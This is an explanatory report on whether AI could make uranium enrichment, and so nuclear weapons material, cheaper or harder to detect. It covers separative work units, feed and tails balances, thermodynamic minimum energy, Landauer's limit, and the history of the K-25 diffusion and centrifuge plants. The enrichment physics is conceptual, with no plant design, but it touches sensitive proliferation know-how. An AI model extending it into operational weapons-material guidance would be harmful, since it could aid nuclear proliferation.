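# Could AI overcome the physical limits on uranium enrichment and weapons production?

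## Enriched uranium and the question about AI

Uranium enrichment is the industrial process of raising the share of one kind of uranium atom, uranium-235, above the 0.7 percent found in nature. Most nuclear power stations run on lightly enriched uranium. Nuclear weapons can use uranium enriched much further, which is hard to make, and this difficulty is one of the main reasons only nine states have the bomb. AI is improving fast enough that people who study weapons or build AI have begun to ask whether the difficulty will last. The answer depends partly on physics and partly on how factories are built.

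### Isotopes, enrichment and separative work

Every uranium atom has 92 protons in its nucleus, but the number of neutrons varies. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. Uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146; the number in each name is the sum of protons and neutrons. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025).

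The rare isotope, uranium-235, matters because it is fissile, meaning it can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. When a slow neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, it releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Uranium-238 does not sustain such a reaction and contributes to a reactor's output only indirectly, by turning into plutonium, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Some reactors, such as Canada's CANDU design, run on natural uranium, but most need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Enriched uranium is classed as low-enriched below 20 percent uranium-235 and highly enriched above that level. Highly enriched uranium is used mainly in naval reactors, some research reactors and nuclear weapons.

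Chemistry, the usual way of separating mixed substances, is almost no help here. A refiner normally looks for a reaction that one ingredient undergoes and the other does not. But an atom's reactions depend on its electrons, and both isotopes have the same number of electrons because they have the same number of protons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains in *What is Uranium?* (2023) that isotopes share their chemical properties and differ in mass. In fact, their chemical properties differ very slightly. A French chemical process that relied on this difference reached the pilot plant stage, but no one took it further.

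Enrichment plants separate uranium-235 from uranium-238 by weight, but a uranium-238 atom is only about 1.3 percent heavier. In uranium hexafluoride, the gas that plants work with, the difference is less than one percent because the six fluorine atoms in each molecule add the same weight to both kinds. A single pass therefore hardly changes the mixture. The first large American plants pumped the gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster, and needed hundreds of stages to reach the desired concentration. Today's plants all use centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier molecules drift outward. Centrifuges must also be linked in long chains, called cascades, and the need for so many repeated steps is the main reason enrichment plants are big.

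The industry measures the work in separative work units, or SWU, which Eurostat's *Glossary:Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) defines as the standard measure of the effort required to separate the isotopes. The unit works like a balance sheet. One stream of uranium enters the plant (the feed) and two leave it: the enriched product and the depleted remainder, known as tails. Textbooks assign each stream a value per kilogram,

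V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the share of uranium-235. The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Multiply each stream's value by its mass, add up the two streams that leave, subtract the one that entered, and the result is the number of SWU.

Producing one kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 percent, with tails at 0.25 percent, takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium. Lowering the tails to 0.20 percent reduces the uranium needed to 9.4 kilograms but raises the enrichment work to 8.9 SWU, so the choice depends on the relative prices of uranium and enrichment at the time. According to the World Nuclear Association, the source of these figures, a typical large power reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year. World capacity in 2022 was 61.5 million SWU a year, enough for roughly 440 such reactors. Four companies held nearly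 all of it: Russia's Rosatom, the European firm Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano.

The number of SWU in a job depends only on the amounts and concentrations of uranium going in and coming out. The SWU is not a unit of energy, and the electricity, machinery and floor space a plant needs for each SWU depend on the technique. Centrifuges, for example, use about a fiftieth of the electricity that the old barrier plants did. This distinction is central to much of the dispute about AI, because a better technique does not change how many SWU a given batch of fuel requires, but it can change the resources needed for each one, perhaps by a lot.

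The other main fissile material is plutonium-239, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), ordinary chemistry can separate it from used fuel, but the fuel is so radioactive that this requires a heavily shielded plant with remote handling, in addition to the reactor.

### Two opposed arguments

The first argument is that AI supplies knowledge, but the real obstacle to nuclear weapons is a shortage of material and plants. This report calls the claim about scarcity the material bottleneck. *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls getting enough fissile material "the most significant technical hurdle" to a weapons capability. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* applies this point to AI, arguing that even if expertise cost nothing, a nuclear weapons programme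 would still face "the irreducible physical costs of enrichment" and of large-scale manufacturing. It therefore treats biological, chemical and cyber weapons as a greater concern, because skill is a larger part of their cost. As early as 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy contrasted nuclear weapons, which had required almost unobtainable raw materials, with newer technologies that would require neither rare materials nor large facilities.

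The opposing argument is that the physical demands of enrichment depend on the technology used and could fall further. Centrifuges have already displaced a method that used far more energy, and several companies are developing laser enrichment in the hope of improving on centrifuges. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that inspectors and intelligence agencies kept the odds of a secret weapons programme low because fissile material was hard to acquire and the plants that made it were hard to hide. They think that AI, combined with new manufacturing tools, could weaken both conditions by making the fuel cycle easier to master and shrinking a plant's footprint, meaning the floor area, power use, purchases and emissions by which outsiders notice it. On this view, fissile material is scarce because of the current state of technology,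 and AI may end that scarcity sooner.

### Three things that "AI help" can mean

People on both sides of the question do not always mean the same thing when they talk about AI "helping" someone make nuclear material. The most familiar kind of help is advice to people who lack skill. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to technical support, with a model guiding a person of average ability through a long, complicated process and helping to fix whatever goes wrong. Researchers call the ability a person gains this way "uplift". Amodei worries mainly about biology, where materials have become much easier to get and expertise is the remaining barrier. His essay mentions nuclear technology only as one of several other fields to which the concern could extend.

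Enrichment is harder for an adviser of this kind to help with, because it also requires uranium, a building and a power supply. Even so, Allison and Herzog expect language models to pass on some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. That would most help a government that has money and industry but too few experienced staff. A small group with none of these would gain knowledge but still lack an enrichment plant.

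A second kind of help is automated research and engineering, in which AI improves the technology itself. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) reviews how industry uses AI and considers what would carry over to the production of nuclear material. It identifies three broad uses. AI can detect equipment faults before a breakdown, tune a known process to get more out of it, and make discoveries, such as new materials or new ways of separating isotopes. Fault detection and tuning make an existing technique more efficient, but only up to that technique's best possible performance. Discovery could replace the technique altogether. The paper gives discovery the most potential, but in 2023 it found few applications in nuclear science that were close to ready. AI research tools have improved a lot since then, so its estimate of readiness is out of date even if its categories still hold. The argument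 that plants could shrink relies mostly on this second kind of help.

Automated industry is a different case, in which machines build machines and AI does the work of the people who now design, operate and repair them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that factories cannot multiply quickly today because they need workers, which they cannot make. If AI could do all the mental work that humans do, Binder argues, it could also control robots, which factories can make. Using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, and assuming no new production technology, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included.

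Binder writes about the whole economy and does not discuss enrichment. If his argument applies to enrichment, the buildings, machines and power stations around it would become cheaper, but the technique would stay the same and each SWU would take as much electricity as before. An automated industrial base on this scale would be very hard to overlook, and its most likely owners are governments and large companies. His argument is therefore much more relevant to how quickly a state could expand its production than to whether a small group could produce anything in secret. It also depends on an AI that can do the full range of human mental work, and Binder does not claim to know whether that will arrive in 2030 or in 2050.

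In December 2026 AI is much further along in digital work than in physical work. Researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, AI systems have proved mathematical results that had long been open, and models have become good enough at hacking that the US government temporarily put export controls on one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release. Language models can also direct robot arms and fly drones, but the examples of robotic dexterity that Binder gave in August were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, which are much easier than building and running a chemical plant. He thinks robots have been held back by their inability to see and think, rather than by their hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. If he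 is right, physical work could catch up quickly as the models improve. Even with better control, though, new machines would still take longer to test than digital work, because somebody has to build a machine before anyone can find out whether it works, while a computer can check a proof or run a program in moments and try again if it fails.

### Why the answer matters

The present system for limiting nuclear weapons focuses on fissile material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections of their civil sites, where inspectors check records, seals and cameras. Some governments also use their own satellite images and other intelligence. Allison and Herzog explain that the system focuses on material because enriching uranium and extracting plutonium have tended to require large buildings or give off detectable emissions,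 while the later stages of a weapons programme are much harder to see from outside. The need to produce material therefore constrains a programme, and its production warns others that the programme exists.

If material stays scarce, these controls will keep working no matter how capable AI becomes. Someone who stole a powerful model, or got around its developer's safety policies, would still need a plant of the kind inspectors know how to look for. The stakes for AI companies would also be lower, because their safeguards would not be the last barrier.

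If plants could become small and cheap, governments would have to control something else, and the alternatives look less promising. He and Degtyarev consider AI algorithms essentially impossible to monitor because open-source versions are available worldwide. They propose that states monitor sensitive training data and computing infrastructure instead. Allison and Herzog similarly warn that detecting secret programmes may no longer be enough, and that governments may also have to regulate the technologies that make such programmes easier.

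Material controls also serve to guard what already exists. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world held about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable material at the beginning of 2025, including about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. A significant part of it is in weapons or available for them. The IAEA's safeguards are meant to detect states that divert civil material to weapons, but the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that the agency has no legal authority over protection against theft. Each state is responsible for its own stocks. A thief who obtained weapon-usable material would not need an enrichment plant, so the bottleneck also depends on how well states guard their existing stocks.

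## What counts as a physical limit

Both sides of the argument about enrichment appeal to limits, but they do not always mean the same kind of limit. *AI and Cheap Weapons* calls the costs of enrichment irreducible and physical, which sounds as if a law of nature sets them. Allison and Herzog treat much the same costs as a feature of today's technology. Either kind of limit can hold engineers up for decades, but a much cleverer engineer could overcome one that comes only from today's technology.

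People use the word "limit" for at least five different things. One way to tell them apart is by what would have to be false for someone to exceed the limit.

| Kind of limit | What sets it | What would have to be false for someone to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A law of nature, under stated conditions | The law itself (where the conditions do not hold, the limit does not apply) |
| Limit of a method | The way one technique works | That no other technique can do the job |
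| Limit of known materials | The properties of the best materials available | That no better material is possible |
| Effective limit | The cost of going further | That the next improvement costs more than anyone can pay |
| Conjecture treated as a law | Experts' belief, without proof, that nobody can do better | The conjecture, which one counterexample would refute |

A very capable AI could not change a law of nature. It could look for new methods, new materials and counterexamples to conjectured limits, and it could also move the effective limit by making research cheaper. If a conjectured limit turns out to be true, no AI could overcome it. Most technologies face several of these limits at once and are much closer to some than to others.

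### Headroom

Headroom is the ratio between today's performance and a stated limit. Large ratios are easiest to give in powers of ten, so a thousandfold gap is three powers of ten. Headroom is the most that anyone could still gain, and what is achievable may be less.

A route-planning problem in Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* shows the difference between the best result found so far and a proven limit. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that measured 855,597 units on a mathematical map. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better route could save at most 69 units. In May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, they raised the proven minimum to exactly the length of Helsgaun's route. His route had been the shortest possible all along, but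 nobody could have known that until the proof was finished more than a year later.

### How much further computing could go

Computing is a good example because a well-understood law limits it and today's machines are far from that limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far AI could go if physics were the only constraint. Its "effective physical limits" are close to the physical limits in the table and have little to do with cost. It measures chip performance in arithmetic operations per joule of energy.

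The relevant law is Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. It states that erasing one bit of information releases an amount of heat E of at least

E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The principle follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the total entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) never decreases. A bit that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. After a reset to 0 it has only one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. Something else has to gain at least that much entropy, and the surroundings do so by absorbing heat. At temperature T, the heat must come to at least T times k ln 2.

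At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is roughly 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because it discards its inputs. Davidson and colleagues consider an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one 8-bit number, which loses eight bits. They round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. When they wrote, in February 2025, chips performed about 10¹³ operations per joule. The ceiling is about three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

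Chips have improved since then, but only slightly if they followed the long-run trend. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a figure that the efficiency of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, efficiency would have risen by about 0.2 of a power of ten in the 22 months to December 2026, and the full 6.5 powers of ten would take nearly sixty years.

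The figure of ten erasures per operation strongly affects the estimated distance from Landauer's limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) made the extremely pessimistic assumption that every one of a processor's 4.3 billion transistors erases a bit in each computation. The paper put that processor only three powers of ten from the limit, and its own inputs imply a gap of less than two. With ten to a hundred erasures per computation, the same processor would have been nine or ten powers of ten away. The pessimistic calculation counts the erasures that an existing circuit might make, while Davidson and colleagues count those that the arithmetic requires. Their count is the right one for a physical limit, because a better circuit could avoid the other erasures.

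The limit of the present method is much closer. Nearly all of today's chips use CMOS, which builds circuits from complementary pairs of transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated the highest energy efficiency CMOS could reach by adding up the energy lost in switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leakage. A transistor probably needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy to keep random thermal motion from flipping a bit. A CMOS circuit turns most of that energy into heat, and one operation on 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches.

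Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. That is a little over two powers of ten, so about four of the 6.5 powers of ten would be out of reach for CMOS. The comparison is rough because one estimate assumes 4-bit numbers and the other 8-bit, and because the CMOS figure is very uncertain. Their range for transistor switching alone covers more than three powers of ten. A computer that worked differently could pass the CMOS limit without any error in known physics.

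Part of the CMOS estimate depends on materials. Charging a wire takes less energy if the insulator around it has a low dielectric constant, which measures how much the insulator adds to the charge the wire stores. The constant is about 4 for silicon dioxide and 1 for empty space, so Ho and colleagues think a gain of more than fourfold is unlikely. Chipmakers may gain less than that, because insulators with low constants are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. A tougher material would solve this. The fourfold limit is firmer, although Ho and colleagues mention research on exotic materials with negative constants, which they leave out of their estimate.

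Chipmakers could also stop well short of all these limits. Davidson and colleagues point out that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does. The effective limit depends on prices and budgets, so it can move while the physics stays the same. If AI made chip research much cheaper, for example, companies could afford improvements that are too expensive today.

Even Landauer's limit can be avoided, because the principle covers only operations that lose information. An AND gate, one of the basic components of a chip, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of the three other pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough extra output to reconstruct its inputs, and every ordinary circuit has a reversible equivalent with added outputs. A computer built from such gates, and designed to recover the energy it stores instead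 of releasing it as heat, could in principle use less than kT ln 2 per step without violating Landauer's principle. Ho and colleagues leave reversible machines out because they would require a substantial redesign of the hardware.

Changing the temperature is less promising. Cooling a chip lowers its minimum energy use, since T appears in the formula, but on Earth a refrigerator would have to pump the heat into a warmer room. The second law sets a minimum for that work too, and even with a perfect refrigerator the total equals the room-temperature minimum.

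### A trusted conjecture that AI refuted

Some limits in computer science come from mathematics instead of physics. The minimum length of the Swedish route has been proved, so no shorter route exists. Other limits are conjectures that researchers trust enough to base further results on. In October 2026, AI refuted one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition involves up to three variables and holds if at least one of them has the required value. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is more than a million for 20 variables and doubles with each extra one. Better algorithms cut the exponent to a fraction of n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan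 Paturi proposed that, for some constant ε greater than zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps, so the fraction cannot shrink to ε or below.

The main reason to believe this was that nobody had done better. Beame (2024) wrote in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that after more than 50 years of effort, the best algorithms for such problems still barely improved on brute force. By then hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

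Researchers also proposed stronger hypotheses related to Impagliazzo and Paturi's, including one based directly on the limits of known methods. Vyas and Williams (2021) explain that three families of algorithms for a generalisation of 3-SAT had all stopped improving at about the same speed, so researchers hypothesised that no algorithm could be much faster.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm, found by AI, that solves 3-SAT in

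2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O stands for a constant factor. Divided by n, this exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below εn for any ε that anyone cares to choose. Both companies published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, as NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported.

Paturi told The Standard that he was surprised at first, which is understandable. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated. A long record of failure to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than it looks when most of the people who could find one do not expect it to exist. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood makes this point in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, where she says that people's belief in another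 conjecture, which an OpenAI model overturned, had probably limited their progress.

The new algorithms removed the conjectured limit on solving hard puzzles, but they have no practical use, so the effective limit is unchanged. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's method beats the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of puzzles with as many conditions as variables, the threshold is about 2^420 conditions, after improvements that lowered it from 2^33,858. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, or about 2^266, so no computer could store such a puzzle. The threshold for general 3-SAT is far higher. Using a simplified model of how much computation the method needs, the paper also finds that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the best earlier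 methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

Much of the research built on the hypothesis can also be kept with small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of ETH's consequences still hold, in slightly weaker form, under a 1990 conjecture called the Satisfiability Hypothesis. This conjecture rules out exponents such as n^0.99, but the exponent that AI found eventually grows faster than that, so it doesn't contradict the conjecture. The paper also lists weaker conjectures to fall back on if this one fails, which seems wise because the evidence for the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also mostly a lack of better algorithms.

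AI can confirm a suspected limit as well as refute one. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model of Valiant's 1979 conjecture. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proof establishes that if a program uses only additions and multiplications, the number of steps it needs to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. This rules out an efficient algorithm of that kind.

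### Why conservation of energy deserves more confidence

Conservation of energy is the principle that the total energy of an isolated system stays the same, even when the energy changes form. Like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it cannot be proved by logic alone and would be refuted by one real exception, but the evidence for it is of a very different kind.

No experiment could have refuted the hypothesis, because it described how running times grow as puzzles get larger without limit. A slow algorithm at any particular size was consistent with the hypothesis being true or false. The evidence for it was that people had looked for better algorithms and failed to find them. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the searchers are, and better ones appeared in 2026.

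Conservation of energy, by contrast, has consequences that physicists can measure in every engine, chemical reaction and particle collision. It seemed to fail in the 1920s, when physicists studying a type of radioactive decay found that the electrons coming out had less energy than they should. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy was not conserved in these decays. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle was carrying the missing energy away, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected this particle, now called the neutrino. Emmy Noether's theorem of 1918 derives conservation of energy from the assumption that the laws of physics do not change over time, so a real exception would undermine much more of physics than this one law.

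More capable AI is therefore much more likely to overturn a trusted conjecture than a well-tested law, because it can try new algorithms and designs but cannot change the results of past experiments. It might still find that a new machine falls outside a law's conditions, as with reversible computing, or that a law breaks down somewhere physicists have never measured, perhaps near a black hole. Such a breakdown is unlikely in an enrichment plant, which handles gas at ordinary temperatures and energies, where physicists have tested conservation of energy and the second law about as thoroughly as anything in science.

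### When a technology is "near the limit"

Nobody can check a claim that a technology is near its physical limit unless it specifies the quantity, the law that bounds it and the conditions under which that law applies. "Computing is near its limit" specifies none of these. The claim has some merit if it means operations per joule on CMOS chips, since a 200-fold gain would take only about twenty years at the recent pace, but that is the limit of one method. Landauer's principle limits operations per joule on any irreversible computer at room temperature, and by that measure the claim is wrong by a factor of millions. The total amount of computing in the world also depends on how many chips are made. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth, even if the chips themselves never improved.

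If someone claims that a physical limit exists but cannot name the law behind it, the limit is probably a method, a material, a budget or a conjecture. Claims about enrichment also need to specify which quantity is limited, because a law that sets a minimum for the electricity, machinery or floor area needed per SWU may not prevent the others from falling.

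## How far enrichment is from its physical limits

An enrichment plant uses natural uranium, electricity, floor space and time. If enrichment were close to its physical limits, each of these would be near a minimum that no design could beat. A kilogram of ordinary reactor fuel is enough to test that. Producing it at 5 percent uranium-235, with 0.25 percent left in the tails, takes 7.9 separative work units (SWU), and textbook formulas give the least uranium and energy it could take.

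### Uranium

Enrichment sorts atoms without creating or destroying any. The uranium-235 that enters a plant must therefore equal the uranium-235 that leaves in the product and the tails, and the same is true of uranium as a whole. Those two balances fix the amount of feed F needed for an amount of product P:

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t),

where p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, tails and feed. Natural uranium is 0.711 percent uranium-235 by weight, so one kilogram of fuel needs 0.0475 / 0.00461, or 10.3 kilograms of feed. (The World Nuclear Association's figure of 10.4 is slightly higher, probably because of rounding.)

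That feed contains 73 grams of uranium-235. Of these, 50 grams end up in the fuel and 23 in the tails, so the plant recovers about 68 percent. A perfect plant, which left none in the tails, would need 7.0 kilograms of natural uranium for the same fuel, so improvements could reduce the feed by at most a factor of about 1.5.

An enrichment plant cannot get more uranium-235 out of its feed than the feed contains, so no design could extract 50 grams from feed that contains 40. This is a physical limit in the strict sense, and it holds whenever no nuclear reactions take place. A reactor uses nuclear reactions to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, but none occur in an enrichment plant.

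Operators leave almost a third of the uranium-235 behind because the last of it is expensive to extract. Applying the SWU formula to the same kilogram of fuel gives these figures:

| Uranium-235 left in the tails | Natural uranium needed | Enrichment work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 10.3 kg | 7.9 SWU |
| 0.10% | 8.0 kg | 12.0 SWU |
| 0.01% | 7.1 kg | 24 SWU |
| None | 7.0 kg | Infinite |

Russian plants normally leave 0.10 percent uranium-235 in their tails, according to the World Nuclear Association, while about 0.22 percent is typical in the West. From the mid-1990s until 2010, Areva and Urenco sent old tails to Russia, which had enough spare capacity to make re-enriching them worthwhile. If AI made enrichment very cheap, more operators would extract more uranium-235 from their tails, as Russian plants do, but this would save at most a third of their uranium and wouldn't help anyone who had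 none.

### The least energy that separation needs

Separating a mixture requires a minimum amount of energy for much the same reason that erasing a bit does. Two gases have more entropy mixed than apart, because each molecule could be in more places. Separating them lowers their entropy, which requires energy that ends up as heat in the surroundings.

For N molecules of which a share x is of one kind, complete separation at temperature T takes work of at least

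W = −NkT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)],

where k is Boltzmann's constant, as in Landauer's formula. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Geodesic bound of the minimum energy expense to achieve membrane separation*, obtain this minimum from an idealised machine. Two membranes start at opposite ends of a box of mixed gas and move slowly towards each other. Each lets one kind of molecule through and blocks the other, so when the membranes meet, the two gases are on opposite sides.

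An enrichment plant only partly separates its uranium, since the fuel and the tails are both still mixtures. To find its minimum, one works out the entropy of mixing for each stream and subtracts what leaves from what enters. The expression −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) comes to 0.0423 for natural uranium, 0.1985 for the fuel and 0.0175 for the tails. Multiplying each (before rounding) by the stream's mass in kilograms gives

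0.4354 − 0.1985 − 0.1626 = 0.0743.

The fuel has more entropy per kilogram than the feed, because 5 percent is closer to an even mixture than 0.7 percent. The total entropy still falls, because the tails are nine-tenths of the uranium and are purer than the feed.

A kilogram of uranium contains about 4.2 moles of atoms, and at 25°C kT is 2,479 joules per mole. The minimum is therefore 0.0743 × 4.2 × 2,479, or about 770 joules. Lifting the ten kilograms of feed to the roof of a two-storey house takes about the same amount of energy.

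Enrichment is far from its physical limit on energy use. Centrifuge plants use 40 to 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association. At that rate, 7.9 SWU takes 320 to 400 kilowatt-hours, or 1.1 to 1.4 billion joules, which is 1.5 to 1.8 million times the thermodynamic minimum.

### Why nobody should expect a million-fold gain

The minimum assumes conditions that no working plant can meet. One of them is unlimited time. The formula is exact only for a reversible process, which goes so slowly that the gas never gets out of balance, and a plant run that way would never deliver any fuel. Chen and colleagues calculate what it costs to hurry. The extra work is at least

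L² / τ,

where τ is the time allowed and L depends on the membranes, the gas and the way the membranes move. Halving the time doubles the smallest possible extra cost.

Even so, separating the gas quickly takes only a little more energy in their example. They consider two moles of evenly mixed gas, which take at least 3.4 kilojoules to separate, and membranes that molecules cross in about a second. Finishing in ten seconds would add about 0.36 kilojoules, or roughly a tenth. Speed alone is therefore a poor explanation for a millionfold gap.

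The membranes matter far more. In the model, they let through every molecule of one kind and none of the other. Nobody knows how to make such a membrane for uranium hexafluoride, because molecules containing the two isotopes have the same shape, practically the same size and almost the same chemistry. Real plants have to push all the molecules and use a slight difference in how the two kinds respond.

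Most of that effort is wasted. *SWU for U and Me* (Bernstein, 2009) traces this point to a 1942 paper by the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls. They reasoned that the usual methods do about the same work on every molecule, but only the work that distinguishes one isotope from the other is useful. Only about one in 70 pairs of molecules in natural uranium contains both isotopes. Fuchs and Peierls accounted for the waste by dividing the entropy change by a term proportional to the share of mixed pairs, which leads to the value function the industry uses to calculate SWU.

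Their reasoning also gives a rough minimum for methods of this kind. If each SWU takes kT for every atom in a kilogram of uranium, 7.9 SWU takes about 80 kilojoules. This is about a hundred times the true thermodynamic minimum, but less than a ten-thousandth of what a centrifuge plant uses. The estimate is weakly supported. Bernstein himself does not find the argument about pairs convincing, because a centrifuge acts on molecules one at a time.

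The table of tails shows how much the SWU depends on this assumption. Extracting every atom of uranium-235 would take infinite SWU, but the thermodynamic minimum for this is only about one kilojoule. A plant's energy use doesn't have to rise in proportion to its SWU if the technique can single out uranium-235, as laser enrichment is meant to do.

Separating in small steps also wastes energy. When a single pass changes the concentration only slightly, the fall in entropy is proportional to the square of the change. A pass that changes the concentration a tenth as much therefore does a hundredth of the useful separation, but pumping the gas takes about as much energy. In a gaseous diffusion plant, compressors restore the pressure after the gas crosses each barrier, and most of the energy they use becomes heat that the plant must remove.

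Diffusion also has a physical limit. At a given temperature, the average speed of molecules is inversely proportional to the square root of their mass, so the lighter kind of uranium hexafluoride moves only about 0.4 percent faster than the heavier kind. A better barrier could not increase this difference, so it could improve separation only up to a point.

A centrifuge separates better the faster it spins. Its speed is limited by the strength of the rotor, the spinning cylinder that holds the gas, which has to withstand the outward force of its own rotation. A material stronger than those now known would raise this limit. Friction, pumps and cooling systems also use energy. Bernstein reports that the physicist Richard Garwin compared the thermodynamic calculation to the ideal cycle for a steam engine, which gives the best possible efficiency and leaves out everything that makes a real engine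 less efficient.

Saving energy also matters less and less. At an assumed price of ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one SWU in a centrifuge plant costs about $5. The World Nuclear Association gives a market price of $92 per SWU in March 2022, so even a machine that used no electricity would have cut the price by only about 5 percent. Enriching the fuel for a 1,000-megawatt reactor takes less than one megawatt, averaged over the year. Most of the remaining cost is in building and running the machines, which the thermodynamic minimum does not limit.

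### From diffusion to centrifuges

Engineers have already closed part of the energy gap, and the big gains came from changing methods. The first large gaseous diffusion plant was K-25, which the US government built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. According to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, its 54 adjoining four-storey buildings formed a U almost half a mile long. It had half a million valves, and its equipment would have stretched about 20 miles end to end. The National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes it as the largest building in the world at the time, on a site of 44 acres.

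President Roosevelt approved the plant in December 1942 at an estimated cost of $100 million, but it ultimately cost $500 million. The Department of Energy puts the workforce at 12,000. *The War Effort in East Tennessee*, from the K-25 Atomic History Center, reports that employment peaked at just over 25,000 in May 1945, though that figure may include construction workers.

K-25 needed so much electricity that it had its own power station, rated at 238 megawatts according to the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. No larger steam-driven power station had ever been built. The builders started on it before the plant itself, partly because they could sell it to the regional electricity authority if diffusion failed. Failure was a real possibility because nobody had yet made a barrier that worked well enough, and the problem was not close to a solution until late 1944, when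 much of the plant was already standing.

Oak Ridge used about 0.9 percent of all the electricity in the United States in August 1945, the peak month, according to the records Reed checked for *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. Many accounts put the share at one-seventh, a figure from the memoirs of the project's district engineer, who Reed suspects was thinking of a share of the regional authority's capacity. Most of the electricity went to the Y-12 plant rather than to neighbouring K-25. Y-12 bent beams of charged uranium atoms in magnetic fields so that the two isotopes followed different curves. This electromagnetic method used about ten times as much energy as diffusion, and the United States abandoned it for uranium soon after the war.

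Diffusion then became the American method for the whole of the Cold War. At its peak, enrichment used 7 percent of the country's electricity, according to one estimate that the World Nuclear Association cites. Decades of experience did not make diffusion much more energy-efficient. The plant at Paducah, Kentucky, which opened in 1952, needed about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU. A French plant at Tricastin, which opened in 1979, needed between 2,000 and 2,400, based on its published power demand and capacity and assuming that it ran all year. That plants opened 27 years apart ended up with such similar figures suggests that diffusion had little room left to improve.

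Centrifuges got below that floor. In 1940 American scientists thought diffusion and the centrifuge were the two methods most likely to work on a large scale. They demonstrated a centrifuge during the 1940s but shelved it because diffusion was simpler. Bernstein names Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom Soviet forces captured at the end of the war, as one of the people most responsible for the later machines. Centrifuge plants came into service in the 1960s. The physics that made them more efficient had been known for twenty years by then, but it had taken that long to build fast, reliable machines.

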